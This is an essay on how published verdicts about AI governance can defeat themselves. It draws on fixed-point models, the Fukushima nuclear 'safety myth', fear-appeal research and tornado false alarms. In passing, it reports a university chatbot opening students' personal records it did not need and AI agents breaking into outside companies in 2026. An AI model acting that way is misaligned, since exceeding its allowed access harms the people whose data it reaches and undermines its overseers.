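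In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. One of his examples, from a 1936 paper on unintended consequences, was Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated while workers grew poorer. Socialists who spread this prediction also encouraged workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described. In another example, from Econlib, early twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation helped spur the farming research that made starvation less likely.

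Sociologists have written far more about self-fulfilling prophecies than about self-defeating ones. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) noted that self-defeating prophecies had received little attention, but he omitted them from his review for lack of space.

The philosopher Karl Popper used one name for both, the "Oedipus effect", by which he meant the influence of a prediction on the predicted event. The name comes from the Greek legend in which a prophecy that a boy will kill his father leads his parents to abandon him, so he later meets his father as a stranger and kills him. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper imagined a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believed it would sell on the third day, and prices would fall a day early. Merton thought such effects occurred only in human affairs. Popper recalled in his autobiography,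 *Unended Quest*, that he had once believed something similar but changed his mind because expectations can help produce the expected result in biology too.

Making a claim can bring it closer to being false without making it false. Suppose a radio presenter announces that the coast road is quicker than the motorway, when the coast road takes 40 minutes and the motorway 60. If a few listeners switch to the coast road, it may take 50 minutes and the motorway 58. The announcement was self-undermining but is still true. If many listeners switch, the coast road may take 65 minutes and the motorway 50. The announcement was then self-defeating, because it is now false but would have stayed true if nobody had heard it.

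An optimistic verdict on AI could fail in the same way as the traffic report. People who warned of famine could be glad to be wrong, but nobody would be glad if a forecast of good governance failed.

### A model of the published verdict

Let g be the published chance that AI will be governed well, and let R(g) be the actual chance once people have reacted to the verdict. Assume for now that there is only one verdict and that everybody believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

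R(g) = 0.9 − 0.6g

The 0.9 is the actual chance when the published chance is zero. In this simple version, people who hear there is no hope work as hard as they can. The 0.6 measures complacency, so each 10-point rise in the published chance lowers the actual chance by 6 points.

| Published chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 36% |

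Suppose people are so alarmed that they work as hard as they would if they saw no hope. A forecaster sees this effort, correctly calculates a 90% chance of success, and publishes it. People then relax, the chance falls to 36%, and the forecast is no longer accurate.

The table also shows how the looser verdict that good governance is "more likely than not" can make itself false. If the public hears this as 60%, the actual chance is 54%, so the verdict is still true, though the chance is well below the 90% that an alarmed public would have achieved. If the public hears it as anything above about 67%, the actual chance drops below half and the verdict becomes false.

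In this model, a verdict stays accurate only if the published chance, g, equals the actual chance, 0.9 − 0.6g. Setting the two equal gives 1.6g = 0.9, so the only accurate verdict is g = 0.5625, the model's fixed point.

A forecaster might find the fixed point by trial and error. The forecaster publishes 0.9, sees the chance fall to 0.36, and publishes that instead. People become alarmed, and the chance rises to 0.684. Publishing 0.684 lowers it to 0.49. Each error is 60% as large as the one before and in the opposite direction, so the verdicts converge on 0.5625. But people have to live through every round, including the first, which leaves them with only a 36% chance of success, and irreversible harm in that round could rule out a second.

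Revising the verdict doesn't work if people react to it too strongly. When the slope is steeper than −1, each extra point of published confidence lowers the actual chance of good governance by more than a point, and each revised verdict is further off than the last. Legislators could produce such a slope, because they either pass a bill or drop it. Suppose good governance has an 80% chance if a bill passes and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Legislators pass the bill if the published verdict is below 50% and drop it if the verdict is above 70%. From 50% to 70%, the probability that they drop it rises steadily, so the actual chance falls 50 points over a 20-point range, which is a slope of −2.5.

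The accurate verdict is then about 59%. A forecaster who starts by publishing 60% is only about one point off, but the actual chance becomes 55%. Publishing 55% raises the actual chance to 67.5%, and publishing 67.5% lowers it to about 36%. After that, the actual chance alternates between 80% and 30% for as long as the forecaster keeps revising.

### Why an accurate forecast usually exists

Despite these examples, it is possible to publish an accurate forecast about people without relying on luck. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did the economist Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls the same year. They proved that at least one public forecast is accurate if the outcome stays within fixed limits and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

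Their proofs use a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, but the reasoning for a single probability is short. If a forecaster publishes a chance of 0%, the actual chance can't be lower, and if the forecaster publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So as the published chance rises from 0% to 100%, the actual chance starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If the actual chance never jumps, it must equal the published chance at some point.

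There may be no accurate verdict if the chance of success jumps at some threshold. Suppose legislators drop the bill once the verdict reaches 60%. Every verdict below 60% then leads to an 80% chance, and every verdict of 60% or more leads to a 30% chance, so none is accurate. In practice, a forecaster rarely knows exactly where legislators will change their minds. This uncertainty smooths out the jump, as in the earlier version of the example, so an accurate probability exists again.

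The theorem does not tell the forecaster how to find this number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model needs to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. Every degree of belief leads to a different answer. Suppose, in the first model, that only half of people's confidence comes from the published verdict and the other half from a private hunch of 40%. Then:

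R(g) = 0.9 − 0.6(0.5g + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.78 − 0.3g

The accurate verdict is now 60% instead of 56%. Nobody has measured how much voters or legislators believe verdicts on AI, so no forecaster could do this calculation with real numbers.

Palacio-Vera describes 1964 work by Rothschild on farm prices, in which the market never settled if the public forecasts were imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no accurate public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

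Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that a forecaster who can influence events can also gain by making them more predictable. The Brier score penalises forecasters by the square of their error. To get the best expected Brier score in the first model, a forecaster would publish about 54.5%, knowing that the actual chance would then be 57.3%. That forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome easier to predict by moving the actual chance a little further from 50%.

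In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson connect this problem to performative prediction, the modern version of the theory, which Juan Perdomo and co-authors introduced in 2020. Perdomo and co-authors studied computer models whose predictions change the data. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They showed that a model repeatedly retrained on new data settles down if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to its predictions. This weak response corresponds to the shallow slope in the first model.

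### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Even an accurate forecast may lead to a poor outcome. In the first model, publishing the accurate forecast gives a 56% chance of good governance. A forecast of 30% would be false, but publishing it would raise that chance to 72%.

A forecaster might therefore want to exaggerate the danger. This works only while people believe the forecasts, and people who discover the exaggeration may ignore the next warning. A safer remedy is to make effort depend less on the public mood. Suppose a law fixes the budget and duties of AI inspectors for ten years, so that R(g) = 0.9 − 0.1g. The accurate verdict rises to 82%, and even if a forecaster mistakenly publishes 90%, the actual chance is still 81%. A binding measure can thus protect against complacency without demanding more effort than an alarmed public was already making, as long as it keeps that effort going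 after the alarm fades.

The straight line also assumes that people work hardest when they hear there is no hope. Some may give up instead. R would then start low, rise as verdicts became more hopeful, peak in the middle, and fall again as people became complacent. Several verdicts could then be accurate. If hardly anyone tries after hearing that AI is almost certainly ungovernable, that forecast comes true, though a more hopeful one might also have come true. Grunberg and Modigliani's result gives no reason to choose the better of the two.

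People's reactions may also depend on what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who contribute to a common good when they think it is in danger, and "trackers", who contribute when they think others are contributing. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Hermits relax when told that everything is under control, but trackers may take the same statement to mean that others are contributing, and join in.

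Both types probably exist in AI governance. Voters who pay attention to AI only when it alarms them resemble hermits. Companies resemble trackers if they would slow down only when their rivals do. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also resembled trackers, since they took more risks after a rival had done so. A credible statement that every leading company will slow down could therefore make voters less vigilant and companies more careful. Critics of optimism usually consider only the effect on voters. The effect on companies depends on whether they believe the statement, and they are likely to want evidence from inside their rivals' laboratories.

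### Japan's nuclear safety myth

For decades, Japanese officials and electricity companies told the public that their nuclear plants were safe. Their claim is the best historical case of an optimistic verdict undermining itself, because several teams later investigated how it had affected preparations for an accident.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, whose defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the emergency generators, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the radioactive releases forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes.

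An independent Japanese investigation in 2012 named "the absolute safety myth" as one cause of the Fukushima nuclear accident. Suzuki explains the phrase in *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a review from a decade after the disaster. The possibility of a nuclear disaster had become taboo, which suited the companies, officials and academics who promoted nuclear power. They gave the public a "small peace of mind" while neglecting the country's "great safety".

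Ordinary complacency explains part of how an optimistic verdict can defeat itself. People who think a severe accident is impossible have no reason to prepare for one. Japan's official 1990 design guide told nuclear companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power because engineers could be expected to restore it quickly, but at Fukushima the loss lasted for days.

The claim also discouraged people who may have doubted it from preparing for accidents, because visible preparation would have contradicted it. A parliamentary inquiry reported in July 2012 that regulators and companies had "consistently and loudly maintained" that nuclear safety was guaranteed. In a passage that Suzuki quotes, it concluded that they therefore shared an interest in avoiding lawsuits by opponents of nuclear power and shutdowns over safety problems. They repeatedly avoided, weakened or postponed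 rules that might keep a reactor from running. If a regulator demanded new equipment for severe accidents, people could ask why existing plants had been running without it.

In 2010, Niigata prefecture planned an emergency drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. An earthquake had damaged the local nuclear plant three years earlier, but the nuclear regulator advised that the drill would cause unnecessary anxiety, and the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. TEPCO admitted in October 2012 that it had feared local people might conclude its plants were unsafe if it added protection against severe accidents.

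The IAEA's 2015 report on the Fukushima accident reached a similar conclusion. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, blamed a widespread assumption that Japan's plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*. Companies accepted the assumption and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it, so Japan was not sufficiently prepared.

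### Belief or self-interest

The inquiries disagreed about how far the people in charge believed their own safety claim. A government-appointed panel, quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*, concluded in July 2012 that companies and officials failed to see the danger because they were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety". The parliamentary inquiry put more weight on regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Japanese companies knew more about their plants than the regulators did, and they lobbied hard through their trade association. If capture is the whole explanation, the safety claim may have been only an excuse.

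Biggs suggests a way to tell whether a belief causes behaviour or merely excuses it, which is to imagine changing only the belief and ask whether people would have acted differently. TEPCO came close to such a test in 2008, when its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach Fukushima Daiichi. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defences. Their inaction suggests that cost and fear of a shutdown mattered. But they may have doubted the calculation, in which case the warning didn't change their beliefs.

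Judges have disagreed about this. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence because it was not convinced that they could have foreseen such a large tsunami. In 2022 the same court, in a shareholder lawsuit, ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2025.

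Other Japanese plants are a useful comparison because their owners worked under the same national claim of safety. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre but survived because Tohoku Electric had built it almost 15 metres above sea level. The company chose that height around 1970, before most of the decades of reassurance, so Onagawa is weak evidence of their effect. Tokai Daini is a better test. Its owner had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps after local officials published a higher tsunami estimate, and the wall kept enough pumps working to cool the reactor. The safety myth therefore made preparation harder but not impossible.

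Self-interest and belief probably reinforced each other. The industry had commercial reasons to promise safety, and once it had done so, any visible precaution became more embarrassing and legally risky. Even an executive who privately doubted the promise then had a reason to take fewer precautions. In the complacency argument set out at the beginning, the audience relaxes, but here the verdict also discouraged the people who had announced it from acting.

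### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI companies have behaved very differently from Japan's electricity companies. Several of their leaders say in public that their products could cause a catastrophe, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published an account of its own embarrassing incident. No AI company has to persuade a town that an accident is impossible before it can build a model. Engineers knew how to protect a reactor from flooding, so a Japanese executive who took the danger seriously could have fixed much of it by building a higher wall or moving the generators uphill. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI model reliably safe, so an AI executive may take the danger seriously and still fail.

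A government that has called AI safe enough for rapid adoption may feel pressure to avoid visible preparations, such as a public exercise in which an AI system escapes control. British ministers have avoided this problem so far. When Narayan reassured Parliament about the incidents of 2026, he also announced money for a response team.

Japan's experience after 2011 suggests that strict law does not remove the problem. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority adopted standards that supporters called the most stringent in the world. Suzuki compares them to homework, in which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and the public takes the passing grade as proof of safety. TEPCO executives told investigators that once a plant met the requirements, neither the companies nor the regulator saw a need to do more. Suzuki calls this a "new safety myth" because it rests on the assumption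 that the regulator has thought of everything.

The authority's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, tried to prevent this misunderstanding. In 2014 he announced that the Sendai plant met the new standards but refused to call it safe. The government still cited the authority's approval as confirmation that the plant was safe when it supported the restart.

Suzuki would prefer the regulator to set goals, let companies decide how to meet them, and talk with them more openly about weaknesses. That might encourage companies to look for dangers the rules don't cover. It could also bring back the close relationships that the parliamentary inquiry condemned, which is why Tanaka insisted on public discussions. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations, expressed doubt that those responsible for nuclear safety had learned to put the public's interests ahead of the companies'.

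### Whether one verdict is enough

The model assumes that people hear the verdict and believe it. No published study appears to have measured whether people hear or believe verdicts on AI, so studies of election forecasts are the closest substitute.

Evidence on how voters respond to polls is mixed. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment that found a bandwagon effect, in which a party gains support because it is rising in the polls, but no sympathy vote for falling parties. People who react this way are trackers, and an optimistic forecast would help to fulfil itself among them. However, *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* calls the existing evidence on bandwagon effects "surprisingly limited". Choosing a party also differs from making an effort, because joining the winning side requires no sacrifice from a voter.

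An experiment by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, published in 2020, is more relevant because it measured effort. People played a game in which voting cost money, and they voted less often when they read that one side had a high probability of winning. Describing the race by each side's expected share of the vote had no such effect, perhaps because a side with a 90% chance of winning may have an expected share of only 55%, which sounds much closer.

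An optimistic verdict can also defeat itself by influencing a single powerful person. Before the 2016 American presidential election, nearly all forecasters expected Hillary Clinton to win. Eleven days before the vote, James Comey, the director of the FBI, told Congress that his agency was examining new emails related to its investigation of her. He later wrote that assuming she would win might have influenced his decision. Clinton lost narrowly, and analysts still disagree about whether his letter was the reason. If it was, and if Comey would have kept quiet without the forecasts, then the forecasts helped cause her defeat.

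Most verdicts on AI have much less influence, because people hear many others. Suppose people hear 20 verdicts that average 50% and give them equal weight. If one author raises their estimate from 50% to 90%, the average rises to 52%, and in the first model the actual chance of good governance falls by 1.2 percentage points. If ten authors do the same, the average rises to 70% and the chance falls by 12 points. Each author can fairly say their own article made little difference, even though the ten together did considerable harm.

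A loss of 1.2 points would still matter if the danger were a catastrophe that killed millions. But no one could detect a loss that small in practice, and an equally small benefit from encouraging people to try could cancel it. The case against a single optimistic article is therefore weak unless its author has unusual influence.

The case that an optimistic verdict can defeat itself is stronger when every source people trust gives the same verdict. For decades, the companies, the regulator and the government all told Japanese citizens that nuclear plants were safe. In late 2026, David Sacks said that AI companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Americans could also hear Dario Amodei and Bill Gates warn that much more was necessary. A legislator who trusts only the White House on AI is closer to the position of the Japanese public before 2011.

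## The costs of pessimism and the wording of a verdict

People who hear that nobody can control AI may stop trying, so pessimism, like confident optimism, could weaken the effort that good governance needs. A legislator has little reason to spend a year on a bill she expects to achieve nothing, and a voter who thinks disaster is certain may prefer not to think about it. Critics of optimism therefore need to show that more pessimistic verdicts would do less harm.

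### What fear does to effort

Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to follow its advice. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain why some of these messages work and others fail. According to her theory, the extended parallel process model, people first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat worries them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

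People then try to control either the danger or their own fear, as Witte (1995) put it in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*. They take the action if they believe in it, but otherwise they may look for a way to feel better. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who doubt they can give up texting at the wheel and persuade themselves that they can text safely.

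Applied to AI, the theory predicts three reactions:

| What people believe | Example of a verdict that encourages it | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is small | "Companies have AI under control" | They ignore it |
| The threat is large and action works | "AI could kill millions, and inspections would prevent it" | They act |
| The threat is large and nothing works | "AI could kill millions, and nobody can stop it" | They avoid or deny it |

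Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this theory and several others in *Appealing to Fear*, which combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. The average effect of a fear appeal was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), so a typical person who saw one was closer to the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than about 61% of the comparison group.

| Type of message | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
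|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also told people that they could do something useful. Messages without this assurance still helped a little on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The popular claim that gloom paralyses people is therefore too strong. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening added nothing, though only 21 samples tested this.

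The difference between 0.43 and 0.21 comes mostly from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. A few researchers varied efficacy within a single experiment. In Wong and Cappella's, a frightening message had no effect on people's intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). Some psychologists still think fear works only on people who feel able to act. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* describes how Kok and colleagues argued this and how other researchers accused them of reading the evidence one-sidedly.

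These results may not carry over to AI governance, because 202 of the 248 samples concerned health, where people can often protect themselves without anyone's help, whereas a voter can't regulate an AI company alone. Governance also takes years of repeated effort, and fear appeals worked less well for repeated actions. Changes in attitude may also fade before people act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

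Warnings about AI often describe an enormous harm without connecting it to the listener's own life. *Appealing to Fear* found that messages stressing only the severity of a harm had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages that also stressed personal risk did. Similarly, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that AI messages centred on human extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rose when messages described nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, though, and it is easier to raise people's concern than to get them to act on it.

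The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick makes a similar complaint in *Big AI to humanity* (2026), calling science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" because they don't show how to reach realistic policies. A verdict that AI is governable in principle can supply what those scenarios lack. Scher's talk about a treaty, for example, combined an extreme threat with a detailed account of what governments could do about it. By Witte's theory, that combination should produce more effort than either the threat or the reassurance alone, provided the audience believes governments might agree.

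### Warnings that do not come true

People may also stop listening if they hear too many false warnings. Tornado warnings provide unusually good data, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter examined whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 hurt more people in places with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed.

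When the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other conditions held equal. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They did not observe people ignoring sirens, so an unmeasured difference between places with more and fewer false alarms may explain the result. But the result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

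Issuing fewer warnings also has a downside. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had raised their threshold for a warning. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons still saw merit in the change. People who warn about AI must also choose a threshold, but they have nothing like the tornado record to base it on.

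Some readers already discount AI warnings. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (September 2026), the writer David Karpf responds to what he calls "yet another" alarm from an industry insider. He accepts that these insiders are sincere but sees no reason to share their belief. He distrusts the community they come from, so his doubts do not depend on a record of failed predictions.

How people word a warning affects whether others can fairly call it false. Suppose a forecaster identifies ten separate dangers and gives each a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the dangers are independent, there is a 35% chance that none does, so the absence of a disaster would be only weak evidence against the forecasts. Someone who announced each time that disaster was coming would have been wrong ten times. Pessimists therefore have their own reason to state probabilities, dates and the precautions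 they expect people to take.

### Whether alarm misdirects effort

Even if alarm increases effort, it may direct that effort at the wrong problem. Many critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

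Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, how serious those would be, or both.

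Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

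People can evidently worry about two dangers at once, at least for a few minutes after reading headlines. A parliament is more constrained, because time a committee spends on one bill can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether attention to existential risk changes what institutions fund and regulate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also looked at policy and public debate, and judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" because attention to current harms had held steady or grown. But attention to both current harms and existential risk may have grown because AI became more important, in which case the trend doesn't show how legislators divide a fixed amount of time.

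Another objection is that alarm helps the largest companies. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout notes that AI companies have paired their warnings with requests for a regulator of their own, an end to state AI laws, and immunity from laws against collusion.

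Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey he cites, over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they can still help pass a bad law. Frightened legislators may accept whatever measure is proposed, so people who raise the alarm have some responsibility to say which measures would help.

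### Treating AI's course as inevitable

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. It differs from pessimism, because a pessimist can expect failure and still think that effort improves the odds. Fatalism also gives AI developers an excuse for racing. An executive can say "if we don't build it, somebody else will" even while admitting that the race is dangerous.

The excuse is weaker than it sounds, because one company's restraint usually still helps when a rival is determined to race, though it helps less. In Gan's model of the White House accord, the danger fell when one company nearly stopped its capability research, even though its two rivals continued theirs. Legislators can do more than one company because they can change the rewards that make racing attractive. For example, rushing becomes less profitable if developers must pay for the harm their models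 cause.

In *The Myth of Inevitability*, published in Just Security on 23 November, Rubenstein (2026) rejects the idea that AI's course is fixed and connects AI safety to industry incentives and the role of law. He argues that unless Congress acts, American states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. States can act even when Congress is deadlocked. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws, though Congress could override them.

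People can also be fatalistic about one measure and hopeful about another. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, thinks a pause in AI development will probably never come, because no company or country can afford to stop first. She still believes governments can oversee the race, and asks for three requirements:

1. Developers register frontier models before deployment.
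2. They report incidents by a fixed legal deadline.
3. Independent auditors examine testing environments as well as released products.

August, an AI auditor, supports the second requirement with one of her own cases. A university chatbot meant to answer general questions had been opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. Engineers noticed and fixed the fault, but nobody had to record it, and August learned of it only because the university had chosen to hire her.

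Her proposals give readers something to demand, which should encourage effort, according to Witte's theory. Her forecast about a pause could discourage people who might have campaigned for one. If governments refuse to negotiate because each has heard that the others never will, the forecast will have helped cause the outcome it predicted. Her reason for the forecast is also a reason to want a verified agreement, under which nobody has to stop first.

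### Between alarm and the status quo

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject both fatalism and the hope that life can stay as it is. They sort opinions by whether AI could transform society and whether slower processes, such as clinical trials and changes in how organisations work, limit how fast it can do so.

Kapoor and colleagues say many AI executives answer yes to the first question and ignore the second, expecting superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation and so concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. People at the opposite extreme understand the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They expect AI to improve quickly and institutions to change more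 slowly, and they want to reform those institutions while preparing society to withstand harm.

Medicine is their main example. If an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

Their position extends the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor opposed both utopian and dystopian visions of AI. Their position avoids one cause of fatalism by giving many people outside AI companies something useful to do. For example, a hospital manager who can't make a model safe can still plan for what happens when it fails.

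The position could still cause complacency if readers take it to mean that slow institutions will give everyone time to prepare. A new drug has to wait for trials, but the AI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 did not need anyone to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks. But their criticism of people who want to slow AI is too broad, because Scher's treaty depends on institutions, including inspectors, monitored buildings and agreements between governments.

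### Whether to shade a verdict

Suppose an analyst believes there is an 80% chance that AI will be governed well, but fears that people will relax if she says so. She could shade her verdict by publishing a lower figure, such as 60%.

One argument for publishing a gloomier estimate than one believes is that the untruth is small compared with the catastrophe it might help prevent. Refusing to misstate a figure by 20 percentage points may then seem self-indulgent. A subtler argument is that the lower figure could leave readers with a more accurate belief. Headlines tend to drop an author's conditions, so a reader who sees 80% may conclude that success is practically certain. If the author believes 80% but publishes 60%, that reader might end up believing 80%.

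This second argument works only for readers who exaggerate what they read. A legislative aide who studies the whole analysis will believe the 60% figure and give poor advice. The analyst would have to know how much each audience distorts her words, and she rarely does.

Shading an estimate is also deception, even for a good cause. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that opponents of fear appeals consider it unethical to persuade people by deliberately frightening them. But people can still judge the danger when a campaigner frightens them with accurate facts, which they can't do when an analyst has changed the number.

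If good effects justify understating the chance of success, they also justify overstating it. The Japanese officials who discouraged a realistic nuclear drill may have thought they were protecting the public. Anyone who condemns the officials' reassurance but accepts exaggerated pessimism because it is useful needs a reason beyond confidence in their own judgement.

Shading an estimate tends to fail once people suspect it. Readers who learn that an analyst subtracts 20 points can add them back, and they may then do the same to an honest colleague, reading her 60% as 80%. In December 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, told The New York Times that he had raised his public estimates of the immunity needed to stop Covid-19 partly because polls showed more people willing to be vaccinated. He recalled thinking, "I can nudge this up a bit." He also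 had scientific reasons, and the true figure was uncertain, but the admission gave his critics grounds to ask which of his other numbers he had adjusted for effect.

Nor does the analyst know that shading would help, since a lower number could push some readers from complacency into fatalism.

The analyst does not need a low estimate of the chance of success to argue for more effort. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would raise that chance from 80% to 82%, and failure would cost $10 trillion. The programme's expected benefit is 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, which is 20 times its cost. People insure their houses without believing that a fire is likely. The analyst can publish her 80% estimate and explain that a 20% chance of catastrophe is still intolerable.

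### Rewriting a confident verdict

She can also state what her belief assumes. Take a typical confident verdict:

> AI is governable. People learned to manage cars and aircraft, and they will learn to manage this.

The second sentence credits "people" in general and gives no date. No observation in the next few years could prove it wrong. A conditional version might use August's three requirements and add a regulator with the power to enforce them:

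> If the United States and the European Union pass adequate laws by the end of 2028, there is about an 85% chance that frontier AI will cause no disaster with more than 10,000 deaths before 2036. Adequate laws would require developers to register frontier models, report incidents by a fixed deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments, and would fund regulators who can stop a release. Without these laws, the chance is about 55%. There is about a 40% chance that they will pass in time. The 85% estimate no longer applies if, after the laws take effect, auditors find that a leading developer hid a serious incident for more than 90 days.

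The numbers are invented, but the form makes the author's optimism easier to examine. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is:

0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 55% = 34% + 33% = 67%

An author who gave only the 85% figure would be describing a world she considers less likely than not. If legislators miss the deadline, readers know that the 55% figure applies. If auditors discover a hidden incident, the author has to reconsider whether the laws work as well as she thought. Without that test, she could blame any failure on a lack of effort and never admit a mistake.

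The conditional figures also hold up better when people react to them. Suppose readers relax, and the chance that the laws pass falls from 40% to 20%. The overall chance then falls from 67% to 61%, so an author who published only the 67% would now be wrong. The 85% and 55% would still be accurate, provided that readers' complacency affected only whether the laws passed. But the overall chance would still have fallen by the same amount, and stating the conditions may not stop readers from becoming complacent.

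Vague conditions are much less useful. Gates's 2023 condition about moving fast set no deadline. Laws can be vague too. According to an analysis in Just Security, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but is vague about the type and amount of mitigation. A verdict that assumed "compliance with the AI Act" would therefore leave open how much work developers had to do.

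Putting the condition first should help, because people who shorten a sentence often cut the end. "AI is governable if Congress acts by 2028" can lose its last five words and still look complete. "Unless Congress acts by 2028, AI will probably cause a disaster" is harder to turn into reassurance, but it misrepresents the author in the example, who puts the chance of disaster below half even without the laws. "Congress has until 2028 to make AI much safer" is short and fits her estimates.

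### If-then commitments and review dates

Companies and legislators can build conditions into the rules. If-then commitments, the form that frontier safety frameworks take, specify what must be done if something is observed. A law can instead set a date when officials must review it or when it expires unless legislators renew it.

| | If-then commitment by a company | Law with a review date | Law with an expiry date |
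|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a decision | A test result | The calendar | The calendar |
| Who can change the rule | The company | Legislators | Legislators |
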